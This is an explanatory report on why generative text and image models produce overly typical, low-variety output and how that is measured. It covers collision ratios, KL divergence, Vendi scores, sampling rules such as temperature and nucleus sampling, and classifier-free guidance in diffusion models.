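# Hyper-typical output in generative models: causes, measurement, and whether it fades as models improve

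## What it means for output to be too typical, and how it is measured

Generative models, such as ChatGPT and image generators, are computer programs that learn from large collections of human work and produce new text, images or other material of the same kind. Their output has a reputation for sameness, such as stories that share a plot and poems that rhyme whether or not anyone asked for rhyme. This report calls the problem hyper-typicality, which is not an established technical term. It means that a model's outputs tend to be more prototypical, less varied or more exaggerated than the data they imitate. A model can have one of these faults without the others.

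Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible text or image and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Language models draw text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a process that *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) describes formally. The model assigns a probability to every possible first token and draws one. It then computes new probabilities for the second token given the first, and so on until the text ends. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

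A base model has learned only to predict its data. Post-training then makes it follow instructions and suit its users, and changes the distribution of its outputs, sometimes greatly.

### Four signals

The plainest sense of "too typical" is closeness to the centre. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey. When the prompt gave only age, race and gender, ChatGPT predicted essentially the same income, close to an average, for everyone who matched on all three, and its predictions varied much less than the real incomes did. They varied more once the prompts included occupation and past earnings. A competent forecaster would arguably do the same, since an average is a sensible guess when there is so little information. Closeness to the centre is therefore a fault when the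 task is to imitate a population, but it may not be when the task is to predict one member of it.

Low variance is a property of a set of outputs, so a reader can't detect it from a single output. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Any one of those answers would be acceptable on its own.

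A model that exaggerates a common feature overshoots the average. In *Cultural Collapse* (2025), Heuser asked nine models simply for a poem, and they produced rhyme 93–99% of the time. In his historical sample, the share of poems that rhymed stayed between 84% and 91% for three centuries, then fell from the late nineteenth century to 4% among postwar poets. The models therefore rhyme more often than the poets of any period he sampled. One could object that the models learned from the web, including greeting-card verse, and not from the literary collections that Heuser sampled. He found no significant difference in rhyme between poems present in training data and poems absent from it, but those poems also came from literary collections, so this only partly answers the objection.

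Models also have habits of their own, which are not a drift towards the human average. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat from 18 models with human writing from before ChatGPT. The human collections contained at most 0.041 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5. Roongta and colleagues note that typography and the age of the collections may explain part of that gap. Such habits also go out of date quickly. The median model now uses "delve", long a notorious mark of machine prose, no more often than the human writers did.

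A detector's success at identifying a model's writing is weak evidence that the writing is too typical. The detector could succeed by looking only for em dashes, even if the writing were otherwise as varied as a human's.

Closeness to the centre and low variance are the easiest pair to confuse. If every output lies near the centre, the outputs must lie near one another, but the reverse does not hold. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, showed judges a reference story and two candidates and asked which candidate was closer to it. When a person had written the reference and the candidates were one human story and one model story, human annotators chose the model's story 72.7% of the time. That figure rests on only 11 sets of stories, but a much larger run with GPT-5 as the judge gave a similar result. Among stories from frontier models and people,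 the human candidate won only 6.8% of the confident judgements. The frontier models' stories behave like the average of a scatter of points, which is closer to most of the points than they are to each other.

For small versions of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the figure was 50%. Their stories were no closer to a human story than another human story was, but they still resembled one another, which means they varied little around a centre that differed from that of human stories.

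### The likeliest output is not a typical one

If a coin lands heads three times in four, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 850 billion times likelier than any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails, but its probability is still only about 3 in 10 trillion. Because more than 10²³ sequences have exactly 75 heads, and many more have close to 75, about 98 runs in 100 will contain between 65 and 85 heads.

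The all-heads sequence is the mode, the most probable output. (People also use "mode" for any peak of a distribution.) The typical set contains the sequences whose log-probability is near the distribution's average. The surprise of a sequence is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. For this coin, the average surprise, or entropy, is 0.81 bits per toss. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of 0.42 bits per toss, so it is well outside the typical set.

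Mudireddy and colleagues proved a version of this for language models without assuming that tokens are independent. As a sampled text grows longer, its surprise per token converges to the average entropy of the distributions the model sampled from. The texts that meet this condition are a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts. The theorem applies to any language model that samples this way, whether its output is dull or wild, so output that falls in a model's own typical set is not evidence of hyper-typicality.

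In everyday speech, "typical" means something else, which psychologists call prototypical. A robin is a more prototypical bird than a penguin. A hundred birds drawn at random from all birds would be typical in the information theorist's sense because they would include the expected share of unusual ones. In a list of a hundred robins, every entry would be prototypical, but the list would be very unlikely as a random sample of birds. Hyper-typical output leans towards the list of robins. It contains too few unusual items, like a sequence with too few tails in the coin example.

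### Counting coincidences

Suppose people give four answers to a question with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives the same answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02. How much less varied are the model's answers?

The collision probability is the chance that two independent draws coincide, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30 for people and 0.537 for the model. One divided by the collision probability gives the effective number of choices, which is the number of equally likely answers that would collide that often. This is 3.3 for people and 1.9 for the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) applies the collision ratio R to language models. R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's, here 0.537 / 0.30 = 1.79. An R above 1 means the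 model's output has too little variety, and an R below 1 means it has too much, which is called over-dispersion.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution q is from the target distribution p. Its formula is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)), summed over all possible outputs x. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It grows fastest when the model gives very little probability to something people do often. Swapping p and q changes the value, in the example from 0.24 to 0.21.

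Two more imaginary models show why one number is not enough.

| Probabilities of the four answers | Collision probability | Effective choices | R | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow model: 0.7, 0.2, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.537 | 1.9 | 1.79 | 0.24 |
| Flat model: 0.25 each | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Reversed model: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.46 |

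The reversed model has exactly the right amount of variety but is the worst imitation of the three, because it favours the answers that people give least. R does not detect this because it compares only amounts of variety. KL divergence registers every kind of error, but it does not distinguish between a model that is too narrow, one that is too broad, and one that has the right variety but favours the wrong answers.

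The effective number can also be calculated from entropy, which gives rare answers more weight. In the example, this gives 3.6 and 2.3 instead of 3.3 and 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues used this version on the time metaphors and got 6.2 effective comparisons, but some models had offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave just one, the effective number was 1.9.

An effective number near two can come from one dominant answer with a few rare ones, as well as from two equally common answers, so it helps to report the share of the most common answer too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) described the time metaphors in its responses as two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues checked the paper by labelling a set of those responses by content, they found that 90.2% used rivers and 3.3% used weaving.

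### Scores for long texts and images

Two short stories almost never match word for word, so counting exact matches is useless for long outputs. The usual alternative is to score how similar two outputs are on a scale from 0 to 1. Most such scores are based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate neural network computes for each text or image, so that items with similar content get similar lists.

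The simplest score is the average distance between all pairs of embeddings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses it to measure variety of meaning. A score near 0 means that all the outputs occupy the same region, and a score near 1 means that they are highly dissimilar. The score rises less with each doubling of variety. If a large set of outputs splits into equally common groups, with a distance of 0 within groups and 1 between them, the average is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

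Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would give 2, 4 and 8 in those cases. It takes a table of the similarities between every pair of n items, divides each entry by n and computes the table's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise its structure. The eigenvalues are never negative and always sum to one, so one can treat them as probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy. It equals n if the items are all completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical. For four texts, three of them identical and the fourth unrelated, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75.

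The choice of diversity score can reverse a ranking on real data. Average distance ranked one molecule generator among the most diverse in its test, but the Vendi score ranked it last because it produced clusters of near-duplicates that were far from one another. For captions of the same photograph, sets written by five people had an average Vendi score of 4.88, equivalent to almost five distinct captions, while sets of five from a program that searched for the most probable wordings scored about three.

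The Vendi score has its own weaknesses. Random noise scores high, as Friedman and Dieng acknowledge, and the score depends heavily on how one defines similarity. There are also several Vendi scores, and according to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), some respond more to rare items and others to duplicates.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on collections that differed in one respect at a time: how many categories they contained, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories lay. No measure responded to only one of these. Average distance, the most popular measure, ordered simulated data well, but its correlation with the true order dropped by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, the best measure. Results for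 individual measures also varied with the embedding model. Su and colleagues advise against using average distance. Findings that rest on it can still have value, but a small difference between two models on that score deserves little weight.

Outputs can also differ in wording but not in meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers for sets of replies to questions such as what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes. The five replies in one set, which included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", had hardly a word in common but all meant the same thing. Scores that count distinct word sequences could not distinguish sets like this from sets with five different meanings, but human raters easily could.

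Vocabulary counts can be misleading for current models too. All 18 models in *SlopBench* had a more varied vocabulary than the matching human collection in all four kinds of writing, so they would rank as more diverse than people by this measure. *Echoes in AI* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in fiction, where a model's first story can seem original and the repeated plot elements show up only after several more.

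Finally, a similarity score needs a fair comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. But any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of them still scored above 0.8, the threshold *Artificial Hivemind* used for convergence. The same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity. It is unknown how much of the remaining similarity would also appear among human answers, because nobody collected human answers to those prompts.

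Xie and Xie's second experiment has a related problem. They had ChatGPT recreate 2,000 scientific abstracts, and variety approached that of the originals only when the prompt contained the full abstract. The original authors had a whole paper to work from, not just a subject or a title.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a single model concentrates its outputs on a few of the possibilities in its target distribution. The term is familiar from generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators. A standard test used images of three handwritten digits and counted how many of the 1,000 possible combinations a generator could produce. A model can produce every mode and still lose variety. Two generators produced all 1,000 combinations, but when Friedman and Dieng measured variety with the Vendi score, the generators scored 747 and 867, against 944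 for the original images. The generators produced some combinations more often than others, but this explained only part of the shortfall.

Model collapse happens across generations, as each new model learns from the output of earlier ones. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this process as removing the tails of the distribution. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur in a model that was never trained on generated text.

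Some researchers confuse mode collapse with model collapse. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that the literature considers mode collapse catastrophic, but it cites studies of recursive training, which concern model collapse. Heuser presents his "cultural collapse" as a variant of early model collapse, although he retrained no models in his experiments. The distinction matters because the prospects of recovering variety differ. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found novel ones among the repetitive majority, especially in response to unusual prompts, so those models could still produce varied poems but seldom did. In model collapse, rare material disappears from the data used to train a new model, and drawing more samples from that model is unlikely to bring it back.

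## How the training objective and the sampling rule narrow output

The output of a language model depends on its probabilities, which come from training, and on the rule for drawing text from them. Either could make output too typical. The evidence against ordinary training on human text is weaker than one might expect. A base model tends to come out slightly too varied, and developers then choose sampling rules that narrow its output, because text drawn without them often falls apart. (Guidance has a similar effect in image generators, and reward-based training narrows output by another route.)

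### Missing an answer and inventing one

Base models learn by maximum likelihood: training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human text in its data as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's distribution. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), penalises different mistakes.

Suppose a model never gives an answer that people give 10% of the time, but gives all the others in the right proportions. Its forward KL is infinite and its reverse KL is only 0.105 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms). If instead the model spends 10% of its probability on answers nobody gives and is otherwise right, its forward KL is 0.105 nats and its reverse KL is infinite. Maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL, so it penalizes a model severely for leaving out answers people give and only mildly for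 giving answers they don't.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the model can't match its target. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, say at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve that minimises forward KL is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It has the same mean and variance as the data, but its most probable value is one that the data almost never take. The curve that minimises reverse KL covers only one peak, so it has less variance than the data. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) calls these behaviours mean matching and mode matching.

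Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that once maximum-likelihood training has converged, a language model's average entropy equals the entropy of its data plus the remaining forward KL between them. A model too small to match its data therefore has higher entropy than the data. The proof implies that the model's entropy should equal its training loss, and this held closely for several sizes of OLMo 2, even though developers usually stop training before it has fully converged. On this account, pretrained models err by assigning probability to text that people would not write, rather than by assigning too much to the most likely tokens. Entropy did fall when the same models were fine-tuned on example answers, also by maximum likelihood, but that was because the answers themselves had low entropy.

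In language model training, reverse KL appears mainly in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to copy a larger "teacher". *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) reports that reverse KL has become the preferred objective because it performs better than forward KL, but that it also reduces the variety of the student's output. Zucchet and Linderman distilled three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's mattered much less. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) finds that reverse KL reduces variety at the points in a text where the teacher itself is uncertain, which is where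 there is most variety to lose.

Reverse KL tends to narrow output, but not always. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it can also increase entropy in some regimes, and in Zucchet and Linderman's simplified model this happened when the student had far too much to learn. Still, distillation is a common way to make small models, so the training objective probably causes part of the narrowness in some of them.

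### Mode collapse in adversarial training

Researchers first studied mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which do not learn by ordinary maximum likelihood. A GAN has a generator network that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator network that estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) shows a failed run in which a generator that should draw all ten digits draws only sixes.

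The generator's score for an image depends only on the discriminator's response to that image, so the score for a convincing six does not reflect that sevens are missing. The discriminator may eventually learn to score sixes lower because there are too many of them, but the generator can then raise its score by switching to another digit without making its output more varied.

Sources disagree about whether the choice of divergence causes mode collapse in GANs. *Generative Adversarial Networks* traces the collapse to a reverse KL term hidden in a common version of the generator's objective. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an earlier guide to GANs, attributes it to the training procedure instead, for two reasons. GANs trained to minimise forward KL still produce few modes, and reverse KL favours covering as many modes as the model has capacity for, whereas GANs often cover fewer. If the tutorial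 is right, mode collapse in GANs is poor evidence about language models, which learn without a discriminator.

### Averages that were not in the data

Image generators of the same period had another fault that looks more like hyper-typicality. *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018) trained GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs, which learn by an approximate form of maximum likelihood) on simple images with exactly controlled features.

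In one experiment, every training image showed a circle that was either 30% or 40% red. The generators most often drew circles that were 35% red, the average of the two, though no training circle had that proportion. When the training circles were 30% or 90% red, the output kept two separate peaks instead of merging them into one, but each peak was more spread out than in training.

The blurring made output more varied, the opposite of mode collapse. After training only on images with six dots, a generator drew anywhere from four to nine. The same models were too varied on a feature that was constant in their data, and too close to the centre on a feature that had two similar values. Lack of data does not explain either result, because the training sets contained hundreds of thousands of images and the features had few possible values. Nor does the training objective, since GANs and VAEs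 behaved alike.

The findings are eight years old and concern small networks and toy images. They show that a generator can produce an average that was not in its data, as the bell curve did above, but not that it will merge every pair of alternatives. A model that picks words from a list also has no obvious equivalent of "35% red".

### Is lost variance inevitable?

Xie and Xie argue that a model's finite number of parameters limits how much variance it can represent. Human lives and texts vary endlessly, so the model must treat similar cases as if they were the same, which discards the differences between individuals within a group. In their view, its output therefore regresses towards the average.

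A limited model must simplify, but it doesn't have to lose variance, because it can represent as randomness whatever it can't represent in detail. A bell curve, for example, has only two parameters and can have any variance.

Their own income example makes this clear. The total variance of income Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

Here c is the information the prompt gives about a person. The first part is the variance between groups of people who share a description, and the second is the average variance within those groups. Reporting each group's average keeps only the first part, while drawing an income at random from the group's real distribution keeps both, so the total variance is right however coarse the groups are. Xie and Xie use this formula to explain why more detailed prompts restored some variance. But a well-calibrated sampler would have had the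 right variance at every level of detail, so their result shows that ChatGPT varied too little within groups. It can't show that learning was the cause, because ChatGPT's post-training or the prompt's request for a prediction could also have reduced the variance.

Skobelev and colleagues approached the question by working out what makes the collision ratio R differ from 1. They imagine training the same model many times on fresh samples of data. Let b(x) be the average probability that these models give to answer x, minus its target probability p(x), and let C(p) be the target's collision probability. Then the expected ratio is:

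E[R] = 1 + (V + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x)·b(x)) / C(p)

V is the variance of the models' probabilities across training runs, summed over all answers, not the variety of any one model's output. V and the middle term, the squared bias, can't be negative, so they always push towards too little variety. The last term, which the paper calls alignment, is positive when the models put their excess probability on answers that are already common and negative when they put it on rare ones.

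The coin from the previous section, which lands heads three times in four, shows how the terms work:

| Model's probability of heads | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 in half the runs, 0.85 in the other half | +0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 in every run | 0 | +0.07 | +0.24 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 in every run | 0 | +0.20 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

In the first row the models are right on average, but R is still slightly above 1 because the runs that overshoot add more collisions than the runs that undershoot remove. In the last row the model is badly wrong and its output is too varied. Imperfect learning can therefore produce either too little variety or too much.

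Skobelev and colleagues measured these terms on two artificial languages with known true probabilities. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 amounts of data. In one language, the models started from random weights, with nearly flat predictions and an R of about 0.24. After training, they were still too varied with the least data but too narrow at most larger amounts. In the other, the models started by concentrating their probability on 32 common tokens, with an R of about 5.2. After training on only 500 sequences, R was still about 4.5, and differences between runs contributed most. The alignment term never accounted for more than 31% of the excess. The two set-ups also differed in model size and language, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

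These models were too narrow more often than one might expect from Zucchet and Linderman's result, probably because of memorisation. Their result ties a model's entropy to its loss on the training data, and a model trained repeatedly on the same few examples can reach a loss below the true entropy of the language. Pretraining on a vast collection of text allows less memorisation than fine-tuning on a few hundred examples.

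### What more human data can fix

Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof treats a collision as a property of a pair of answers, so the gap in collision probabilities can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the forward KL divergence for pairs, and that divergence is twice the one for single answers. The gap is therefore at most the square root of the single-answer divergence, and must approach zero as that divergence does. For the narrow model in the previous section, the gap is 0.237 and the bound is √0.24, or about 0.49.

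The bound is weak for long texts because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. A model that is off by 0.01 nats per token has a KL of 1 after 100 tokens. The bound, √KL, is then also 1, which makes it useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound is also weak when people's answers are very diverse. If two people give the same answer one time in a thousand, a total KL of just 0.0001 nats still permits a collision probability of 0.011, which would be an R of 11.

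The practical evidence comes from two experiments in which Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on human data. In the first, they used answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and asked for one of the listed answers. In the second, they used human solutions to programming problems, and measured the similarity of two programs by the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one into that of the other.

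| Model | Survey R before | Survey R after | Code R before | Code R after | Programs that parsed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% |

The values of R are medians over many questions or problems, and the survey columns give the range across the three surveys. Three of the four models began with far too little variety in their survey answers, and all four ended close to the human level. Their answers also got closer to people's actual choices. The median share of probability that would have to move for a model's answers to match the human ones fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. For respondents left out of training, R ended between 1.01 and 1.05.

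Fine-tuning on small amounts of data sometimes made calibration worse. The smaller Qwen model was almost perfectly calibrated on the American General Social Survey before fine-tuning, but its R then rose to 2.22 before recovering. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

The code results deserve less weight. The similarity score covered only programs that Python could parse, which initially meant about one in seven of the larger Qwen model's programs. The models also ran with different default settings. The apparent excess variety in both Qwen models could partly reflect which programs could be parsed.

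All four models had already been through instruction tuning, so their narrow starting points aren't evidence about maximum likelihood on its own. But plain maximum-likelihood training then moved models towards the human level of variety, which shows that such training doesn't always reduce variety. However, the surveys supplied thousands of answers from the population that the models were meant to imitate, and nobody has a comparable sample of all the stories that people might write for a given prompt.

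### Why developers don't sample from the full distribution

If base models are too varied, the obvious remedy is to sample more conservatively. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed why some remedy was needed. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes by sampling from its full distribution, it produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a quotation that read "Lunch, marge."

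"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes the incoherence of text sampled from a model's full distribution to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable at a given point but together carry a fair amount of probability. If each token has a 1% chance of coming from that tail, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one tail token.

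One odd token also makes others more likely, because it creates an unfamiliar context in which the model's predictions are less certain. The model is trained to predict the next token of human text, but in use it continues its own text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of generated words drifted away from that of real language as the text went on. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same in newer base models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. By the models' own probabilities, human text was about equally surprising throughout, but the models' output became steadily more surprising. The common sampling rules exist largely to suppress this over-dispersion.

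### Temperature and truncation

Temperature controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the most likely tokens. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The order stays the same, but the effective number of choices, measured as one over the sum of the squared probabilities, falls from 2.6 to 2.0. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one.

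A modest change at each token compounds over a whole text. Ten independent choices like this one offer the equivalent of about 16,000 equally likely sequences at a temperature of 1 and about 1,000 at 0.5. R is 1.3 for a single token and about 16 for the ten-token sequence.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2, the three tokens above become 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number it keeps varies with the context. After "the capital of France is" it may keep one token, and after "she opened the box and found a" it may keep hundreds. No single k suits both, because a k small enough to exclude wrong answers to the first makes the second bland.

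These rules undo some of what maximum likelihood encourages. If truncation removes a token that a person would have used, the forward KL is infinite, however sensible the model's text looks. Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect. When Cao and colleagues lowered it in steps from 1 to 0.8, each step reduced the excess entropy but made the models worse at predicting human text. They proved that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method lowers the probability of tokens that would lead to confused text later, instead of all unlikely tokens, but it needs too much computation to be practical.

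Whether truncation makes output hyper-typical depends on the setting. Holtzman and colleagues compared the average surprise of GPT-2's text with that of human text. Text sampled from the full distribution was more surprising than human text, and text from top-k sampling was less surprising. Nucleus sampling could match the human average if they tuned p, but it still excluded the least likely tokens. Xie and Xie's argument about sampling is stronger than their argument about parameters, since they also point out that developers often set temperatures below 1 in addition to truncating.

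### Why the most probable text repeats itself

Training and searching for the most probable output maximise different things. Training looks for the parameters that make a fixed body of human text most probable. Once those parameters are set, the search looks for the single text to which they assign the highest probability, which is the mode. The most probable text need not be the best, because the mode can be quite unlike a normal sample, as in the example of the coin that lands heads every time.

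Beam search is a common way to look for the most probable text. It extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. When Holtzman and colleagues kept 32 candidates for the unicorn story, the output repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. With 64 or more, the highest-scoring continuation was to stop immediately.

When Holtzman and colleagues repeated a phrase in GPT-2's context, the probability of the phrase rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Once a loop has begun, continuing it becomes the most probable output. Human text alternates between predictable and surprising words, and a search for high probability removes the surprising ones.

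The training data may be part of the cause. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and repetition in output. When the researchers prevented the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training, loops became much rarer. Repetition is also less of a problem in translation, where the source text largely determines what comes next.

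### Text that convinces people and gives itself away to software

Truncation removes the strange words that readers notice, but it leaves a statistical trace. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues tested this with 192-token passages from GPT-2. They trained a separate classifier for each sampling rule, and asked university students to judge a smaller set of passages after a short introduction with ten examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

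| Sampling rule | Classifier accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Full distribution | 79% | 71% |

Top-k sampling produced the passages that were hardest for students to recognise as machine-written and easiest for software. Under top-k sampling, the 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of the probability, whereas in human text the same share was spread over at least 1,100 tokens. Classifiers can detect these passages more easily because they can count the slight excess of common words, which readers don't notice.

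Nucleus sampling fits the pattern less well. The students did no worse on it than on the full distribution, perhaps because a p of 0.96 removes so little text from consideration. Each rule had only 50 passages, so small differences between the students' scores mean little. *DetectGPT* (2023) later tested five models, and its results support the finding about software. Both kinds of truncation made detection easier on average, because they raise the probability of the text under the model that wrote it.

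The classifiers had mostly learned to recognise a sampling rule. The one trained on top-k text was right 90% of the time on new top-k text, but only 44% of the time on text sampled from the same model's full distribution.

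## Guidance and aesthetic tuning in image generators

Image generators can sample conservatively by using guidance, which reduces variety, as a low temperature or truncation does in a language model. Unlike them, guidance can also push images beyond the average of what the prompt describes. Many developers also tune their generators towards images that people rate as attractive, which favours certain looks regardless of the prompt.

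### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images, in amounts ranging from a trace to so much that nothing of the image remains. For each amount of noise, a neural network learns the score, which is the direction in which a small change would make a noisy image more probable. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and uses the score to remove a little of it at each of many steps. The DDIM sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always produces the same image, while the DDPM sampler adds some fresh noise at every step. Many text-to-image models, including the Stable Diffusion family, work on a compressed version of the image (a latent), which a decoder converts into pixels.

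The GANs that produced the best faces before diffusion models had a simpler control. In StyleGAN, a face generator from Nvidia, a list of numbers called a latent code determines the face. The truncation trick pulls each code z towards the average code z̄:

z′ = z̄ + ψ(z − z̄)

With ψ = 0.7, every code moves 30% closer to the average, and the variance of the codes falls to 49% of its original value. With ψ = 0, every code produces the same average face. Users accept the loss of variety because codes far from the average are more likely to produce malformed faces. The trick doesn't exaggerate anything, because it moves codes towards the average and never past it.

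### How guidance works

When a diffusion model simply samples from what it has learned about a prompt, the images tend to be incoherent and to match the prompt poorly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that nobody is sure why. The usual remedy comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which likens the effect of guidance to truncation and low-temperature sampling. A single network learns to predict scores both with a prompt and with a blank in its place. At each step, the sampler computes both scores and combines them:

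guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w · (∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x))

Here x is the image, c is the prompt, ∇ log p is the score and w is the guidance weight. A weight of 0 ignores the prompt and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prompted sampling. Above 1, the sampler goes further in the direction that separates prompted images from images in general. The distribution this aims at is proportional to

p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

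By Bayes' rule, this is the same as p(x) · p(c|x)^w, apart from a constant. The target multiplies how common an image is by how clearly it fits the prompt, and w sets how much the fit counts, so raising w makes borderline examples less likely. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that an older form of guidance, which relies on a separate classifier, works by steering images away from regions where the classifier is uncertain.

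A one-dimensional example shows what this does to the output. Suppose x measures how orange an image is. Over all images, x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and for images of sunsets it has mean 1 and variance 1. With w = 3, the logarithm of the target is

−3(x − 1)²/2 + 2x²/4 = −(x − 1.5)² + constant

which is a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. The guided sunsets vary half as much as real ones, and on average they are more orange than real ones. A low temperature would also have reduced the variance, but it would have left the mean at 1. The overshoot happens because sunsets are more orange than other images. On a feature where sunsets are no different from the average image, guidance would only narrow the output.

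Guided sampling only approximates this target. The sampler needs scores for noisy images, and sharpening a distribution before adding noise gives a different result from sharpening it afterward. Bradley and Nakkiran proved that neither standard sampler reaches the target in general. They also derived an exact solution for a case with the same two variances. The variances below come from their formulas, and the means follow from the same equations.

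| Distribution of orangeness | Mean | Variance | Share more orange than the average real sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sunsets | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Target at w = 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 76% |
| DDPM at w = 3 | 1.75 | 0.39 | 89% |
| DDIM at w = 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 98% |

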